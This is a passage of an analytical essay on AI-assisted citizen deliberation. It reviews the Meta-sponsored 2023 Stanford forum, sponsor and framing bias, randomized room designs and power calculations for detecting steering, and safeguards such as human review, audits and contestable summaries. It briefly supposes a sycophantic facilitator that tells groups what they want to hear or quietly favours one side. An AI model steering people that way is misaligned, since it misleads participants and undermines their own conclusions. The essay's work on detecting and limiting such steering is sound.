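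An automated facilitator is also an example of the technology under discussion. Participants who have no other long experience of AI may leave with a better opinion of AI in general if the facilitator was patient and polite, or a worse one if it kept interrupting them, even though they have learned little about AI in hospitals or in hiring. A human moderator does not cause this problem, and a simple speaking queue probably causes less of it, although participants who hear that the platform is "AI-assisted" may still credit AI for an enjoyable session.

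The sponsor's interest is a separate problem, and it exists even when no language model speaks to the group. Meta, which sponsored the 2023 forum, makes chatbots. A company that pays for a deliberation will naturally ask questions that are useful to it, such as how humanlike its product should be, while the public might have preferred to ask whether it wanted the product. Participants also knew that Meta was the sponsor, since they were asked in the closing survey to evaluate Meta as well as the discussions. Some may have been kinder about AI out of politeness to the company.

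### Why views of AI improved in 2023

The share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose by 4.1 to 8.8 percentage points in the four countries. No language model wrote to the groups, so the possible sources of steering are the agenda, the briefing, the experts and the conversations.

The organisers attribute the rise to learning. In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu says it was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI and "underscores the value of informed discussion". A sceptic could attribute it to framing instead. Participants spent a weekend with materials about what chatbots could do for them and how to make chatbots better, which could have led them to see AI as something to improve rather than resist. People unfamiliar with AI would also be easier to influence this way, so the pattern Siu describes fits both explanations.

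Eight more specific statements about chatbots provide a better test. The table shows the change in the percentage who agreed with each.

| Statement about AI chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They save companies time and resources | +0.3 | +5.4 | +9.8 | +4.4 |
| They help people become more creative | +4.9 | +9.1 | +6.8 | +4.7 |
| They will make people feel less lonely | +0.1 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +5.7 |
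| They replicate biases in their training data | +2.9 | +3.9 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
| They raise concerns about privacy and security | +1.9 | +9.7 | +7.4 | +2.3 |
| They may misunderstand or answer incorrectly | −1.7 | +4.3 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| They will cost students the ability to think critically | −7.1 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −0.7 |
| They increase the spread of fake news | −8.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |

Agreement with all three favourable statements rose in every country. Participants in all four countries also became more likely to agree that chatbots are biased and raise concerns about privacy. This suggests that they learned about drawbacks as well as benefits, since a forum that simply promoted chatbots should have reduced agreement with the five criticisms. However, they worried less about students' thinking, and Brazilians worried much less about fake news. Those are harms to society, while privacy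 and bias are closer to the agenda's questions about how a chatbot should treat its user.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, and the published significance tests don't help much in identifying which, because at least one result is probably marked incorrectly. Chang and colleagues mark Brazil's 2.9-point rise on bias as significant but not the American rise of 11.7 points, although the American sample was larger.

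Across five factual questions, the share of participants who answered correctly rose by an average of 11.4 percentage points in Germany, 9.5 in Spain and the United States, and 3.7 in Brazil. But opinions of AI did not improve most where participants learned most. Germans learned about three times as much as Brazilians, but opinions improved by almost the same amount in both countries. Spaniards and Americans learned equally much, but positive views rose nearly twice as much in Spain. Four countries are too few to rule out learning as the explanation for the improved opinions, and what people learned may matter more than how much. For example, learning that chatbots invent facts gives people little reason to like them better, unless they had feared something worse.

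A simpler possibility is that some participants tried a chatbot and liked it. Between the two surveys, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points, and the invitation evidently led some people to try one. Any resulting improvement in their opinions would come from using a product rather than deliberating about it, but it would still be an effect of the forum.

*Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary in the trade publication MediaPost, suggested that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about AI through advertising campaigns. The results do not support this even if the learning explanation is correct, because the participants had heard arguments on both sides and questioned competing experts, and advertisements usually offer neither opportunity.

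#### The organisers' reply

An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which is a good answer to the suspicion that Meta simply got the result it paid for. An independent-minded committee can stop a sponsor from putting advertising in the briefing. But the committee also provided many of the experts for the panels. If its members shared a blind spot, the experts might have had it too, and participants would have been less likely to hear about it.

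The control group is a stronger safeguard against some explanations. Stanford CDDRL writes that it ensured the results accurately reflected the effects of deliberation. It helps rule out that month's news as the cause, but its members had no briefing, discussion or access to experts, so any difference between the groups shows the effect of the whole package. The comparison cannot separate learning from framing, because both are part of that package. The published comparison also covers only the proposals, not the question about AI's overall impact, so part of the rise on that question could have happened without the forum.

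The best evidence in the organisers' favour is that several shifts did not suit the sponsor, since a company that wanted to personalise its products would be unlikely to choose them. Participants turned against chatbots secretly using past conversations, even though the proposal promised "the best user experience". Relative to the control group, Brazilians' support for standardised answers that do not use personal data rose by 0.51 points on the ten-point scale, and their opposition to humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user rose by 0.52. Spaniards moved 0.61 points towards confining task-based chatbots to their task.

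The agenda may also have influenced participants through subtler framing. It presented informing the user as the alternative to acting in secret, and participants mostly rejected what a chatbot might do secretly. Germans and Spaniards each became about 0.6 points more willing to let chatbots use emotional cues if the user is informed, and Spaniards became 0.7 points more willing to let them be as humanlike as possible on the same condition. A company can meet this condition with a short on-screen notice, which costs it far less than giving up the feature.

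## Testing for steering and limiting it

Every participant in the 2023 forum had the same agenda, so nobody can calculate how much of the improvement in views of AI came from the agenda's framing. Organisers of a future event could give different rooms different versions of the system and compare how far opinions move in each.

### What an ordinary control group cannot separate

Suppose support for letting AI agents shop without asking rises by 12 points among participants and by 2 points in a control group. News or repeated questioning probably accounts for the 2 points. The other 10 come from the event as a whole:

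participants' change − control group's change = effect of deliberating + effect of the system

The surveys would look the same whether deliberating caused all 10 points of the change or only 4, with the other 6 coming from a facilitator that kept mentioning convenience. A larger control group would only measure the total more precisely. The Norwegian design, in which two groups deliberate on different topics, doesn't separate the two effects either, because both groups use the same system.

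Now suppose the organisers randomly assign half of the rooms to facilitator A and half to facilitator B, with the same briefing and experts:

change in A's rooms − change in B's rooms = effect of A − effect of B

Comparing facilitators A and B cancels out the effects of the news and the briefing, but also any bias the two facilitators share. If both describe regulation as a burden, the comparison may show no difference. Adding rooms that have only a queue and a timer would expose such a bias. To find a bias in the agenda, organisers would have to vary the agenda as well.

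A shared expert panel can also hide steering. If facilitator A leads participants in its rooms to ask about convenience, participants in B's rooms hear the answers too. A short extra survey before the panel would measure the difference between the two groups while they are still separate.

### Assigning rooms at random

Organisers can already change many of the settings worth testing on the Stanford platform, including the order of arguments, which arguments appear by default and how soon a quiet participant gets a nudge. To measure how a setting shifts opinion, they need to keep it the same for a whole room. Randomly skipping nudges is not enough, because the same person may receive one nudge and miss the next, and a survey at the end cannot show which of them affected her opinion.

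Latecomers tend to end up in the last rooms to fill, so organisers should pair rooms that fill one after the other and toss a coin to decide which room in each pair gets facilitator A and which gets B. Both versions then get a similar share of latecomers. The software also assigns people to rooms again each time they arrive for a session, so organisers have to make sure that someone who had facilitator A on Saturday doesn't get B on Sunday.

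People who leave early present another problem. Parisi and colleagues, who ran the charity experiment, excluded a whole group if any member dropped out, and lost 15 percent of the participants in their second study. With the same individual dropout rate, that rule would exclude about four in ten rooms of ten people. It could also hide the fact that one facilitator drove more people away. It is better to analyse everyone who completes the final survey as part of their original room, and to report how many people left under each version.

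The main outcome should be participants' private survey answers, because satisfaction and agreement can stay the same while opinions shift. In the second charity study, satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 with either facilitator or with none, even though one charity's share fell by up to 5.5 points.

Comparing overall averages can also miss steering. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, among the problems designers must address. A sycophantic facilitator might encourage the larger side in each room. Favourable and sceptical rooms would then move further apart, with little change in the overall average. Researchers should also compare how much the rooms' averages vary under each version.

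If participants' opinions depend on which argument appeared first, the system has distorted the result, since the order has no bearing on which argument is better. But a facilitator may also change the result legitimately, for example by getting a quiet nurse to describe her experience with screening software. Researchers would need to read the transcripts to tell this apart from the effect of a biased summary.

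### How many rooms a test needs

For two equally large sets of rooms, a test with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level needs:

rooms in each set = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation of room averages ÷ shift to detect)²

Suppose the organisers want to detect a shift of 5.5 points, as in the charity experiment, and the rooms' average changes have a standard deviation of 12 points. They need 2 × (2.8 × 12 ÷ 5.5)² = 74.6 rooms in each set, which rounds up to 75. With ten people in each room, that is 1,500 people across the two sets.

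The figure of 12 is a plausible assumption. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale and 5 percent of the variation is between rooms, as in the Finnish example, averages for rooms of ten have a standard deviation of about 11.4 points.

| Rooms in each set | People in total | Smallest shift the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 10.6 points |
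| 46 | 920 | 7.0 points |
| 75 | 1,500 | 5.5 points |
| 300 | 6,000 | 2.7 points |

The four-country forum of 2023 had 1,602 participants, so a test of this size would have needed nearly all of them. A single country had about 400, enough to detect only a shift of more than ten points. Even the full forum might have been too small, because Gelauff and colleagues' figures imply that participants spent an average of only two of the 3.8 scheduled hours in the rooms. If a facilitator had opposite effects in two countries, combining the countries' results could also hide those effects.

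Existing experiments on language-model facilitators are small by this standard. Córdova and colleagues had 46 groups in each condition, enough to detect a large rise in correct decisions. But their estimated odds ratio of 2.69 had a confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could have been slight or very large.

Testing all 38 proposals of the 2023 forum at once would require even more people. The simplest correction for chance findings is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 38, which raises the requirement to more than 150 rooms in each set, or over 3,000 people. Organisers would do better to choose two or three proposals to test in advance.

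They could also build up a sample over several events by showing half of the rooms in every deliberation the arguments in favour first and the other half the arguments against first. This comparison works for any topic with arguments on both sides, so it could draw on more events than a test of one company's facilitator on one AI policy.

### Restricting what the system can do

Most organisers cannot recruit 1,500 people for a test, so they need safeguards that work without one. The most effective is to limit the system to procedure, such as keeping time and managing a queue, so that it cannot summarise a group wrongly or invent an argument. The Stanford platform largely follows this rule, although its nudges quote arguments from the agenda. The rule does not correct a biased agenda, and procedure can also favour some people over others.

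*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) criticises the platform, arguing that equal speaking times suit neither people who need longer to tell a personal story nor those who prefer to listen until late in a session. This overstates how rigid the platform is, because the limit applies only to each turn and people can speak again by rejoining the queue. However, someone who loses her train of thought may not want to do so.

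Another safeguard is to have a person approve what the AI writes. Gelauff and colleagues already require this for most live interventions, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the Habermas Machine's drafts before the group sees them. A reviewer can catch an invented quotation or an insulting summary, but is less likely to notice a slight preference for one side, because each message may look reasonable on its own.

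Approval also takes a lot of labour during live discussion. The charity experiment's "principles" facilitator posted about four messages in five minutes. At that rate, 75 rooms would produce almost 60 messages a minute. If each message took 20 seconds to check, the organisers would need about 20 reviewers, who might start approving messages without reading them properly.

A slower schedule makes approval more practical. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages. Chwalisz and colleagues report that participants received an AI summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it. The facilitator did not have to keep up with a live conversation while reviewing, and a mistake in the summary could not interrupt one. The assembly used software from Dembrane, a company that one of the paper's authors co-founded,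 so an independent evaluation would be useful.

### Opposed authors and competing models

Organisers could ask opponents to write the agenda together. For a forum on AI agents, a developer and a consumer group could each write their arguments and add proposals that the other had left out. The consumer group would probably have added the question of who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Each side would also have to approve how the screen displayed its arguments, because a strong objection could otherwise be hidden behind "View details".

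This safeguard misses opinions that neither side holds. A developer and a consumer group may both assume that people will use AI agents, leaving nobody to argue for doing without them. Organisers could reserve one item for a proposal from participants.

The permanent Paris Citizens' Assembly has adopted part of this idea. The assembly's secretary general says opposition parties were invited to every plenary, according to an essay by Chwalisz in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues). Citizens, politicians and civil servants then turned 43 ideas into the 20 measures of a bill on homelessness, which the city council adopted in July 2024. Opponents could object before the text was final, but this is weaker than letting them write half of the briefing.

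Using models from several developers reduces dependence on any one company. If three models have unrelated biases of about five points each, and each runs a third of the rooms, the typical error in the overall result falls to 2.9 points. Organisers can also compare the models' rooms. With Parisi and colleagues' correction for comparing three models, the example above would need 100 rooms per model, or 3,000 people. Neither step deals with a bias that all three models share.

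### Letting outsiders check

Publishing a prompt lets readers see what the organisers asked the facilitator to do. Parisi and colleagues published theirs, so readers can find the questionable sample message about "people over planet". But readers cannot tell from a prompt how the model will behave. In the first study, Gemini had a different prompt and seemed to shift money towards an animal welfare charity. This evidence is weak because the unfacilitated groups used for comparison came from the second study, but it is still a reason to repeat tests whenever the prompt changes.

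Logs record what the facilitator wrote. An auditor who also has the exact model and settings could give another model the same conversation and compare the two summaries, but could not tell how the group would have reacted to the other model's summary.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) recommends that governments disclose their use of AI in public participation and consider open-source software and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. New York City's participation website shows why both matter. It runs on the open-source platform Decidim but relies on Google for automatic translation, so outsiders can inspect only part of the system.

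Outside custody means that an independent body runs the platform and keeps the records, as Stanford does for Meta's forums. Without it, a sponsor with an administrator's powers could interfere unnoticed. The custodian could still steer the deliberation, and a university that built the platform has its own interest in good results. The custodian also does not control a language model on a company's servers unless the contract fixes the version. With an open-weight model, it can keep its own copy.

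Only participants can check whether a summary reflects what they meant. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that participants should question and revise AI summaries, and they quote a practitioner's warning about a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. A right to contest a summary works best if one person can use it alone, because if the group had to vote on each objection, the majority could keep a minority's argument out. The software could display each objection beside the summary without a vote.

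The right to contest an AI's summary of one's remarks does not help a participant who fails to notice an omission or feels too tired to object. However, the objections are useful data. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes asking whether an AI is harsher on certain ideas or alters some more than others. If critics of a proposal contest 12 percent of the summaries of their remarks and supporters contest 3 percent, the organisers should investigate, even if neither group has complained about bias.

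Recent guidance from the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law also combines testing with human oversight. According to Digital Watch's *New blueprint ensures fair AI in democratic processes*, it recommends testing the accuracy of AI that analyses public submissions across demographic groups. Such tests could show that a tool misreads immigrants' submissions more often than other people's, but they would not detect a tool that summarises everyone accurately while always putting the same argument first.

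### What the safeguards cost

Openness conflicts with privacy. The Stanford platform's logs contain speakers' names, audio recordings and details of people's devices. Removing names may not be enough, because a neighbour could recognise a participant from her story about losing a job. People may also avoid telling such stories if they expect publication. Organisers could publish the settings and the facilitator's messages, and let independent researchers read the full transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to trust those researchers. Publishing transcripts only from rooms where everyone consents would be less informative, since people who agree to publication may talk differently from those who refuse.

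Adapting the system to each country makes steering harder to detect. A prompt that sounds neutral in English may need different wording in Hindi, and the new wording needs its own test. Detecting a 5.5-point shift separately in four countries would take 6,000 people. As a compromise, organisers could use the same basic prompt in half of each country's rooms and a local version in the other half. They could then compare countries using the rooms with the shared prompt, and compare the two halves within each country to see what the adaptation changed.

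The hardest choice is how much a facilitator should say. In the charity experiment, the participants who cared most about how the group divided the money were the keenest to have a facilitator. A silent system has fewer ways to steer people, but it may let a confident speaker control the discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues favour facilitation that helps participants learn to run the discussion themselves and then gradually withdraws. They also suggest privately asking someone who is struggling to explain her view which experience or value lies behind it. This question doesn't introduce an argument or summarise anyone's view, but a model could still steer the group by asking one side more often. Organisers could count how often each side is asked, and compare opinion shifts in groups with and without the question.
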